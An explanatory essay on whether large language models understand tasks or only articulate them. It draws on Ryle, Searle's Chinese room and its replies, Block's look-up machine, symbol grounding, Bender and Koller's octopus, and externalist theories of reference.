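# Do language models understand tasks or only articulate them? Philosophical accounts of understanding in AI

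## What it means to understand a task and what it means only to articulate it

A large language model is a computer system that has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and produces text piece by piece. Such systems can explain how to carry out most tasks that people have written about. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists dispute whether the systems also understand those tasks. They often agree on what the systems do, but they disagree about what understanding is.

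A model that handles only text can give sound advice about fixing a dripping tap: turn off the water, open the tap to drain the pipe, unscrew the valve, replace the worn rubber washer, and put everything back. It can't do any of this itself because it has no hands. The model can also describe how to fix a computer program that always leaves the last day out of a shop's monthly sales total. But if someone connects the model to tools for editing files and running programs, it can make this repair itself and check the new total.

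Saying how to do a task, doing it and understanding it usually go together in people, but not always. Some plumbers mend taps well but explain the work badly. A child can read the steps from a leaflet without knowing what a washer is. A lazy programmer can appear to fix a sales program by typing in the correct total for March, but the program will then print that total every month.

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review article by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, starts from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. Someone who sees this can also tell what would change if something were different. For example, someone who understands how a tap works can tell that if it still drips with a new washer, the metal seat beneath the washer is probably worn, and that if it has ceramic discs, there is no washer to change.

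Language models are a hard case because they can usually give those answers too. A good model may still be answering sensibly at the tenth follow-up question, while the child is lost at the first. But the model gives its answers in words, and articulating a task means putting into words what the task is, how one does it and why. The difficulty is whether articulating a task this well amounts to understanding it or is at most a sign of understanding.

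### How a language model and an agent work

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adjusts the numbers for one token based on the tokens before it. The numbers for "bat" may at first fit both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

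In pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm compares that forecast with the token that came next in a real document. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the right token would have been more probable. It repeats this over a vast collection of text. Whatever the weights encode about washers is there because it helped to predict sentences that mention washers, not because anyone wrote in a rule. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against picturing the result as a giant table of stored sentences, because although models do reproduce some passages word for word, most of their output recombines patterns from many sources.

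A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question about a tap, it might add a second question about a tap, as a page from a web forum would. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Human raters then judge its outputs, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Both steps change the weights set in pretraining, so Lin rejects the idea that they merely add a removable filter over a neutral core. Many recent models also go through reasoning training, which teaches them to write out a chain of intermediate tokens about a problem before they answer. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that this improves results on tasks involving logic and relations.

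An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. To fix the sales program, the model first outputs a command to run it. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result, a total that is one day short, to the model's input. The model then outputs an edit to the faulty line, the software applies it, and the loop repeats until the total is right. The model still produces each output by next-token prediction, but its outputs now change files, and the results come back as input. Tools can greatly improve a system's performance. Lin cites GeneGPT, which couples a language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A claim about what language models cannot do therefore needs to specify which system it is about.

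### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) is a classic philosophical treatment of the gap between reciting and doing. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but he may still play stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position on the board, or sees it and cannot apply it. Ryle concludes that knowing how to play, which a player exercises in playing, is different from knowing that certain propositions are true.

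Ryle used a regress argument against the view that an act is intelligent only because the person first considers the right rule. People can consider a rule well or badly. If every intelligent act required first considering a rule intelligently, that consideration would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with written instructions that call for a screwdriver. To follow them, a person must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If this knowledge consisted of more instructions, she would need further instructions for applying those. Following the leaflet about the tap likewise requires knowledge that cannot consist only of more instructions.

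Ryle's view was widely accepted for decades before Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Part of their case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains in detail, is grammatical. "Mary knows where her piano is" means that Mary knows the answer to a question, and an answer is a proposition. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so Mary knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows is a way she herself could swim. They also answer Ryle's regress argument with a reply that goes back to the philosopher Carl Ginet. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking about it, yet still acts on her knowledge that turning it opens the door. If people can use knowledge automatically in this way, the regress never starts.

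That reply is a good one, but it doesn't resolve the case of the chess player. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells someone who can't swim, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The listener now knows a proposition of the right form, but she might still drown if she fell into the pool. Stanley and Williamson answer that to know how to swim, she must know the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find the phrase obscure, or suspect that it assumes the know-how it is meant to explain, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such modes cannot solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese's attempt to give the phrase content is the most helpful for thinking about machines. She models practical representations on computer programs. On her account, a system represents a task practically when it breaks the task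 down into operations it can already execute.

The two running examples differ by Pavese's standard. An agent can break the repair of the sales program into opening a file, changing a line and running the program again, and it can execute each step. A text-only model that produces the words "unscrew the valve" can execute no such operation. A defender of the model might compare it with a pianist who has lost her arms, since some who side with Stanley and Williamson hold that she still knows how to play. Ryle's side can accept this because she keeps a general ability that her circumstances stop her from using. But the text-only model never had the ability. It looks more like a ski instructor who can explain a stunt he cannot do himself, although the instructor has presumably at least stood on skis.

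Success is not enough for knowing how, either. Katherine Hawley gives the example of Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps on the packet. Susie annoys him whenever she tries, but she does not know how to annoy him. An agent that reached the right monthly total by accident would be in a similar position.

### Does S understand T?

Ryle and his critics are arguing about knowledge, which philosophers usually take to involve belief, and it is controversial whether AI systems believe anything. Chen and colleagues ask whether a system S understands a target T, which can be addressed without settling whether AI systems have beliefs. They want people who make claims about understanding to say which account of it they are using and what S and T are, but they don't defend any single account themselves.

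- A base system is a general technique or architecture, as in "do language models understand plumbing?"
- A trained system is one particular model with its weights frozen.
- An embedded system is a trained model with access to resources while it runs, such as web search, tools or a person's prompts. The agent that mends the sales program belongs here.
- A distributed system is the model and its resources as a single unit.

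Understanding might be distributed between a model and its user. If a householder with a spanner follows the model's advice and reports what she finds under the valve, they mend the tap together, and the understanding might belong to the pair but to neither alone. We also need to specify what is understood. A system might understand the word "washer" but not the repair, or the fault in a program but not what a shopkeeper wants from her accounts.

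Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two core types. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having representations, or other inner structure, that correspond to the target. The worry is that a system might have this structure but not use it. Few people would credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if she commonly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed the law encoded in her neurons. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what the system can do, and philosophers who hold such accounts differ over which abilities count. These abilities are hard to test because every test covers a finite number of cases, while an ability extends beyond them. Someone has to decide how far it extends, and a system that its developers have tuned to a test may do well on that test and badly on similar tasks.

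An account of either type of understanding can also require a certain causal history. Suppose an image classifier puts some photographs in "class 949". If it understands anything about strawberries, that is partly because its training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. A text-only model is connected to taps through writers who have handled them, and philosophers disagree about whether such an indirect connection is enough. An account can also require subjective experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her teenage daughter that she knows nothing about love yet. The mother means that her daughter has not had the experiences that go with the word, not that she misuses it. Experience seems irrelevant to understanding plumbing, but it is harder to dismiss when an AI therapist has to understand a grieving person.

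### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

To show how much depends on the choice of account, Chen and colleagues invent two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for 1 second, 2 seconds and so on, and returns the entry. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance in metres, t the time in seconds and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a fall of 2 seconds:

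d = 0.5 × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 metres

Air slows falling objects, but the formula ignores this. Suppose the object in LOOK-UP's table really fell 19.2 metres in 2 seconds, and the test accepts only 19.2. LOOK-UP's answer is then correct and EQUATION's is wrong. The cruder system can therefore score higher, and in the example it does, answering 83% of the inputs correctly, compared with 76% for EQUATION.

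Two imaginary scientists accept these figures and still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance on the test at least partly constitutes understanding, and therefore that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply than EQUATION. Dr Decode thinks that the test gives only indirect evidence of understanding, and that EQUATION understands more deeply because its inner workings capture how distance depends on time. Further measurements of the two systems will not settle the disagreement, because it is about how test performance relates to understanding.

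A model-based account supports Dr Decode's view. An ability-based account could favour either system, depending on which performances count. If only this test counts, it favours LOOK-UP. But if both systems are asked about 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP fails because that time is not in its table, while EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres, which is roughly right. Researchers who test for understanding usually care about new cases like this one, so most people who hold an ability-based account would also prefer EQUATION.

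LOOK-UP's 83% score depends on which questions the tester chose. Suppose LOOK-UP answers correctly whenever the time is in its table and incorrectly otherwise. Then 83% of the test questions were in the table. If half of the questions had come from outside it, the same system would have scored 50%.

The comparison is harder if understanding requires a certain history. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to particular falling objects, including the effects of air on them, and it might have some claim to understand those objects, though hardly gravity. Chen and colleagues do not specify EQUATION's origins, so readers who imagine different origins may disagree about whether it understands. Requiring subjective experience gives no ready way to separate the two systems.

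The lazy programmer's repair is LOOK-UP with a single entry. Similar examples include John Searle's Chinese room, where a man answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, and Ned Block's machine, which converses using look-up tables.

A test score can be evidence of understanding without being what understanding consists in, as a fever is evidence of an infection. On one core account the score is evidence of inner structure, and on the other it is evidence of a wider ability. But a score that is good evidence about people may be poor evidence about machines. Law students who do well in the American bar exam have usually also learned to handle cases unlike those in the exam, and licensing bodies rely on this. Chen and colleagues cite a result that put GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in the top 10% on the same exam. GPT-4 had no experience of legal practice, and its score might not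 reflect the same ability to generalise. Anyone who infers legal understanding from its score needs a reason to think that the link between score and ability also holds for the model.

### The positions and where they part

Philosophers who disagree about language models set different conditions for understanding a job like mending the tap.

| Position | What a system needs in order to understand the job |
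| --- | --- |
| Searle's Chinese room argument | More than a program, because handling symbols by rule is never enough |
| Theories of reference | The right connection, perhaps through other speakers, between the word "washer" and washers |
| Embodied cognition | A body that perceives and handles things, or what comes from having one |
| Heidegger and his successors | A place in the web of tools, purposes and roles where a dripping tap makes sense as a nuisance |
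| Meaning as use | Command of the relevant words within a practice whose participants correct one another |
| Ability-based accounts | Good performance across a wide range of cases, new ones included |
| Model-based accounts | Inner structure that corresponds to taps and guides what the system does |

Some of these conditions are compatible with each other. *On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof, 2025) applies a pluralist view of concepts, inspired by Wittgenstein, to talk of understanding in generative AI. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. He credits current models with a good deal of the first and none of the second. Someone who thinks only one kind counts as understanding will find this distinction unsatisfying.

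The real disagreements are over four questions. Can a system understand a task through relations among words alone, or must its words be connected to things like pipes and washers? If they must, is it enough that the people who wrote the training text had handled pipes, or does the system need to interact with things itself? If a system has performed well wherever people have checked, does it matter how it works inside? And does understanding a repair require having something at stake in it? An agent that fixes the sales program has a stronger case on some of these questions than a text-only model describing a tap, because it acts on the files it describes and receives the results. But nothing in this process shows that the agent cares whether the shop's accounts come out right, and for Heidegger's successors, whether it cares is a large part of whether it understands.

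## The Chinese room argument and its application to language models

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because it relied on a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the claim that a computer running a program like this literally understands the story. He called that claim strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

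### The man in the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols by their shapes alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

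The same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has the same input, output and program as a computer would have, so if following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand it either. Searle grants that understanding can come in degrees, since he understands French less well than English and German less well than French, but he says that he and the computer don't understand Chinese at all.

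Suppose one of the messages is about a dripping tap. The man looks up the shapes and passes out flawless Chinese instructions for replacing the washer. The sender follows them and fixes her tap, but the man never learns that it was dripping.

Searle argued that a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He accepted that some machines can think, since he held that brains are machines of a kind, and he allowed that Martians with quite different chemistry might think too.

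### The formal version

Syntax concerns the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics concerns what they mean. Someone told that all glorps are snids and that Fred is a glorp can infer that Fred is a snid from the form of the sentences alone, with no idea what a glorp is. Intentionality, in the philosophical sense, is the property of being about something, and is unrelated to doing things on purpose. The belief that the tap is dripping is about the tap, whereas undirected anxiety isn't about anything. A leaflet on taps is also about taps, but only because people write and read it that way, and Searle thinks the same is true of everything a computer prints.

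In 1984 Searle restated the argument with three premises, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives in roughly this form:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

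The third premise rests on the story of the room, so the formal version of the argument is no stronger than the story. Anyone with a good reply to the story can reject the premise.

Other critics object to the step from programs to computers that run them. A program on a shelf can't add, but a running computer is a physical thing whose states cause other states. David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax doesn't suffice for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and so following a recipe doesn't suffice for making a cake. Searle had argued in 1980 that whatever causal properties a particular computer has, the same program can run on something that lacks them, such as a set of water pipes. This answers critics who think understanding depends on properties peculiar to silicon, but not those who think it depends on the pattern of causes and effects that every running copy of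 the program shares. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do and not by what they are made of, hold the second view.

### The replies

The systems reply accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't understand any Chinese, including the word for "hamburger".

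Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that a person understands whatever any system inside him understands. Jack Copeland denies this, arguing that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve those equations themselves. Searle complains that the systems reply insists that the system understands, with no evidence except that it gives the right answers. The complaint is fair, but Searle set out to prove that there is no understanding in the room, and a stalemate would leave that unproven.

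According to the virtual-mind reply, running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole system, much as one games console can run two characters with different personalities. The philosopher David Cole imagines someone asking in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle's height or breakfast. One program might even answer in Chinese and in Korean with two different sets of memories, while each answerer denies knowing the other's language. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't the man, and his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that no other mind there understands it.

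Searle's original paper comes closest to addressing this reply when it discusses "subsystems" inside the man who has memorised the rules. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, Searle writes, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and the question was whether somebody else knows more. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who examined the exchange in 1989, says that Searle has not adequately answered the reply. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could produce an understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the person carrying it out. Cole's argument shows whose understanding it would be if there were any, but it doesn't show that there is any.

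Defenders of the robot reply accept that the isolated room doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that a computer's symbols could come to mean something if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, because the robot would see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle first notes that this concedes his main point, that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols.

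A language model agent that repairs a shop's sales program is in much the same position as Searle's robot. The model receives the wrong total as tokens and produces its edit as tokens. A man doing the model's arithmetic by hand could fix the program without knowing that there was a shop. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle's argument about the robot proves too little. A man in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, but it doesn't follow that every link is wrong. Searle gives no argument that covers them all, and the exchange is now part of a wider dispute over whether connections to things can give symbols their meaning.

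In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. If the speaker understands the story, the reply goes, the copy must too. Searle replaces the computer with an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and has the man open and close the valves according to the program. He says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument has changed here. In the original room, Searle could appeal to his own inability to understand Chinese, but now he relies on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things.

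Critics have challenged that intuition with other thought experiments. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagines surgeons replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. She would go on talking just as before, but if Searle is right, she would at some point stop meaning anything by her words, and it's hard to say when. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare the room with a man who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light because he is waving it far too slowly, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves.

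To produce one token, a typical language model does about one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, a man doing one operation per second would need more than 4,000 years to produce a single token. As Maudlin points out, slowness doesn't rule out understanding. The existence of people who think a billion times faster than we do wouldn't show that we understand nothing. But nobody has reliable intuitions about a process that slow, which is a reason to distrust the sense that it's obvious what is or isn't going on in the room.

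### Block's machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that is easier to judge. Its programmers list every sensible conversation lasting up to an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins exactly as this one has and prints its next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers do. All the intelligence in the conversation comes from the programmers, and nearly all philosophers agree that the machine has none.

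In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block used the machine to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems might behave alike in every actual or possible situation and still differ in intelligence. Block's claim is weaker than Searle's, because it denies intelligence to one way of producing good answers but leaves open that another program might be intelligent. Block was an early supporter of the systems reply.

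A language model can't be a machine of this kind. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 20 tokens, about 15 English words, is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³, or about 10⁹⁴.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a rumour that GPT-4 had well over a trillion weights. Even if each of a trillion (10¹²) weights could store a whole row of the table, the network would hold only one in every 10⁸² rows it needed.

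Most of those strings are gibberish, and Block's list contains only sensible conversations. If only ten tokens would make sense at each step, 10²⁰ strings remain, which is still 100 million for every weight. For a question of 40 tokens, the number is 10⁴⁰. The training data could not have contained even all the sensible 20-token strings. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, and a text of that length contains at most 3.6 trillion different 20-token strings, or about one in 28 million of the sensible ones. Yet a model gives an output for any of them, so it must compute most of its answers from something far more compact than a list.

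A language model has no room for a table of replies to every possible message, but this is weak evidence that it understands them. A pocket calculator that adds eight-digit numbers can handle about 10¹⁶ different sums and has no room for a table of them either, yet few people think it understands arithmetic. A program that looked only at the last two tokens would need a table of 2.5 billion rows, which would fit easily. It would have a reply to every message ever written, but the replies would be incoherent.

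The count also can't show whether a model memorised a particular answer. Networks can memorise a great deal, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of huge numbers of examples even though the labels were assigned at random and there was no rule to find. A model might recite the standard advice on a dripping tap almost from memory, because that advice is all over the internet, but it is less likely to have memorised the fix for a fault in a sales program that somebody wrote last week. Millière and Buckner therefore propose starting from the hypothesis that a model is only a Blockhead, the usual nickname for Block's machine, and looking for evidence against it. Like Lin, they argue that models are more than that because they can recombine patterns from their training text. Experiments are needed to find out what structure inside a model does this, because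 counting can't identify it.

### Learned rules and numerical vectors

Searle's argument doesn't depend on how many replies a rule book would have to list, because his rule book can contain any program. But his main example was Roger Schank's story-understanding program, which used scripts that programmers wrote by hand. A language model's rules are learned and operate on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Some people think this difference fundamentally changes whether the argument applies.

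Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models refute Searle's argument. He asks readers to plot animals on a graph with deadliness on one axis and speed on the other. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake closer to the scorpion (about 3.2 units) than to the tiger (about 7.3). A language model places words in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings tend to be close together, so "shoe" is near "boot" and both are far from "tree". Wright concludes that such a model has semantics, because a word's position records properties of the thing it stands for. Searle might insist on a connection to real objects, but many models now take images as well as text and can name an apple that someone holds up to a camera.

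Searle anticipated much of this, writing that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and applied to any computer simulation of human mental life. The vectors are numbers, which the man in the room can add and multiply. Given the weights, he could compute that one list of numbers is close to another without knowing that the first belongs to "rattlesnake". Wright's axes are meaningful to readers because Wright has labelled them. The man could also do the training by hand, by following rules for adjusting each weight. Searle had already considered a robot with a camera in 1980.

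Wright also says that Searle's room contains only rules for turning some symbols into others, and nothing that relates symbols to meanings. This isn't quite right, because the first batch of Chinese writing is a script, the structure in which Schank's program kept its information about restaurants. Searle had already considered a program with organised information about its subject, and he thought the organisation made no difference.

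The use of vectors doesn't refute Searle's argument, but it helps people who already accept one of the replies to it. The Churchlands and Andy Clark agreed with Searle about Schank's programs but thought he was wrong about neural networks, which they believed worked more like brains. No network could hold a conversation when they argued this, around 1990, but people who take their view today can point to systems that do. Wright's definition of understanding also fits this view, since it requires information processing that works in broadly the way a brain's does when a person understands. Searle would reject this model-based account for the same reason he rejected the brain simulator.

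### Does meaning require consciousness?

Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding and intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about things), and mentions consciousness only in passing. By 2010 he described its conclusion as being that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". In his later work, he also held that mental states can be about things only if they are at least potentially conscious. The philosopher Terry Horgan draws the same lesson from the Chinese room, arguing that genuine intentionality requires states with a felt character. If they are right, a language model's sentences mean nothing to the model unless it has conscious experience.

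Several objections to tying understanding to conscious experience have force. We say that toddlers and dogs understand some words, and we don't first establish what their experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical person who answers "12" when asked for the sum of 5 and 7, but whose conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determined what she understood, she would have misunderstood a question she answered correctly, and would presumably go on doing so undetected for life. Daniel Dennett argues that Searle has confused having meaning with being conscious of having it. Larry Hauser doubts the testimony of the man in the room for a related reason. The man's impression that he understands nothing doesn't prove that he is right, although a man who understood Chinese without ever noticing would be a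 very strange case.

Consciousness alone would not be enough for a machine to understand what it says. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, describes someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and acts deliberately, but the signs mean something only to Egyptologists. Searle's example shows the same thing, because the man in the room is also conscious. Consciousness might still be necessary for meaning, but the copying example doesn't show whether it is.

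Krzanowski argues that the copier lacks commitment, in that nothing the copier writes is true or false as far as he is concerned. Krzanowski thinks that language models lack this too, and that Searle's point still applies to them. One of his arguments is that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. That may well be so, but a child who had heard only nonsense would also know nothing about taps, and this is no evidence that children who have heard people talk about plumbing know nothing about them.

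### What becomes of the evidence from behaviour

Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so if his argument is sound, no answer could ever show that a program understands. A model might answer a hundred follow-up questions about the tap, and an agent might repair a new fault in the sales program every day for a year, but the man in the room could have produced the same outputs by following the same rules. Searle accepts this. He says we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but would stop treating its behaviour as evidence of a mind once we learned that a formal program accounted for it.

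Critics object that we have only behaviour to go on when we judge whether other people understand. Searle replies that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Critics still ask what could justify the attribution. Suppose that visitors from another planet learned English and discussed novels with us. We would surely say that they understood English without first examining what was in their heads. Evolution raises another problem, because it selects for what organisms do. If a system without understanding can do everything that a system with it can, then understanding gave our ancestors no advantage, and it is hard to explain why we have it.

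Alan Turing proposed testing whether a computer can pass for a person in typed conversation. He compared this test to oral examinations, which show whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) sides with Turing and argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. Anyone impressed by Block's machine will think this goes too far, because that machine would pass the examination too. But examiners don't worry that a student might be such a machine, and they learn something from her answers. On Searle's view, they would learn nothing about whether a computer understood from its answers to the same questions.

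Searle can say that the difference is detectable because we can look at the mechanism, but he never says what to look for. He holds that understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, or powers equal to them, but he doesn't identify those powers. Since he grants that brains also run any number of programs, finding a program inside something doesn't settle whether it understands. On Block's view, investigators could help settle that question by examining whether a model retrieved its advice about the washer or worked it out. For Searle the result would make no difference, because a program could do either.

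## Whether words learned from text alone can refer to things

In his reply to Searle, Jerry Fodor left open which links between symbols and things might give the symbols meaning. Philosophers call the relation between a word and what it stands for reference. For example, "Paris" refers to the city of Paris. A text-only model has processed the word "washer" many times but has never had contact with a washer, so it's unclear whether the word refers to anything when the model produces it.

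Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols inside a computer could have a meaning of their own, and not only for the people who read them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more strings. In an English dictionary, "washer" might lead to "ring", "ring" to "band", and "band" back to "ring". A reader who already knows some of the words can escape this circle, but the learner knows none. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) concludes that some words must get their meaning from something other than a definition, and that once enough of them do, definitions can supply the meanings of the rest.

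Grounding is whatever connects words or inner states to the things they are about. Harnad, unlike Searle, thought that a machine could have it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains his proposal that a learner reduces the traces objects leave on the senses to the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. This grounds a basic set of words, which can be combined to define others. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by sight can learn "zebra" from a definition. A text-only model seems to have the definitions without the grounded basic words, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols.

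### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes a similar case against language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He can't see the islands and knows no English, but he is good at spotting statistical patterns. In time he can predict how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

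While they chat about their days, A notices nothing. She then sends instructions for a coconut catapult she invented. O has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but he gets by with vague praise of the kind B used to send. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, and she begs for advice on how to defend herself with some sticks. She may die before she finds out that she has been writing to an octopus, because O doesn't know what bears or sticks are and can't help her.

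The story supports two claims. The first is that a system trained only on form (the marks and their arrangement) has "a priori no way to learn meaning", which *Climbing towards NLU* defines as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The second is a prediction that a learner of form will sooner or later fail at some task and reveal that it hasn't learned meaning.

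The prediction now looks wrong. A current chatbot can give sensible advice to someone who faces a bear and has a few sticks, such as to back away slowly and not run. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, cites results at or above human level on tests of analogy, synonyms and whether one sentence follows from another. Bender and Koller could reply that O had read only two people's messages, while a chatbot has read a great deal about bears, and that their claim concerned systems trained only to predict strings, while chatbots are also trained on human ratings. But models without that further training already do many things that O was supposed to be unable to do. Either these models know what "stick" refers to, or giving useful advice about sticks doesn't require knowing it.

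A chatbot's good advice does not refute the claim that words learned from text alone cannot, in principle, refer to things. A could follow the chatbot's instructions because she knows what sticks are, whether or not the chatbot's words refer to them.

### How speakers refer to things they know nothing about

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, a view called externalism. Putnam described people who can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", her statement is false, because "beech" refers to beeches even when she uses it. Nothing in her beliefs or experience separates the two trees, but her word still refers to beeches because her community has long used it for them and she defers to people who know about trees.

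Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ rather than H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had dealt with. Kripke argued that names refer through a chain of speakers. Someone names a thing, others pick up the name and pass it on, and a later speaker can use it to refer to that thing even if she would describe it quite wrongly.

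In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask readers to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The ants have said nothing. Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. He has said something about Peano, though it is false because Gödel proved this. Luke's only information about Peano is one mistaken sentence he read. His beliefs fit Gödel better than Peano, but his word still refers to Peano because the use of the name he picked up goes back to Peano.

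A language model could learn from the same mistaken sentence and repeat it. If a lack of experience and true beliefs doesn't stop Luke from referring, it shouldn't by itself stop the model. The words in the model's training text are more than shapes, because each has a history of use that leads back to things. The model doesn't need access to that history, which Luke also lacks.

Strictly, this doesn't contradict Bender and Koller. They deny that a learner exposed only to form could learn what words refer to, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the learner's words refer. If the octopus counts as having joined A and B's community, his word "stick" might refer to sticks even though he couldn't help anyone use them against a bear.

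### Whether reference needs an intention

Kripke's own account raises an objection to extending the chain to machines. In a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), he says that someone who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark breaks the chain. A language model may have no intentions at all, and if so, it never joins the chain.

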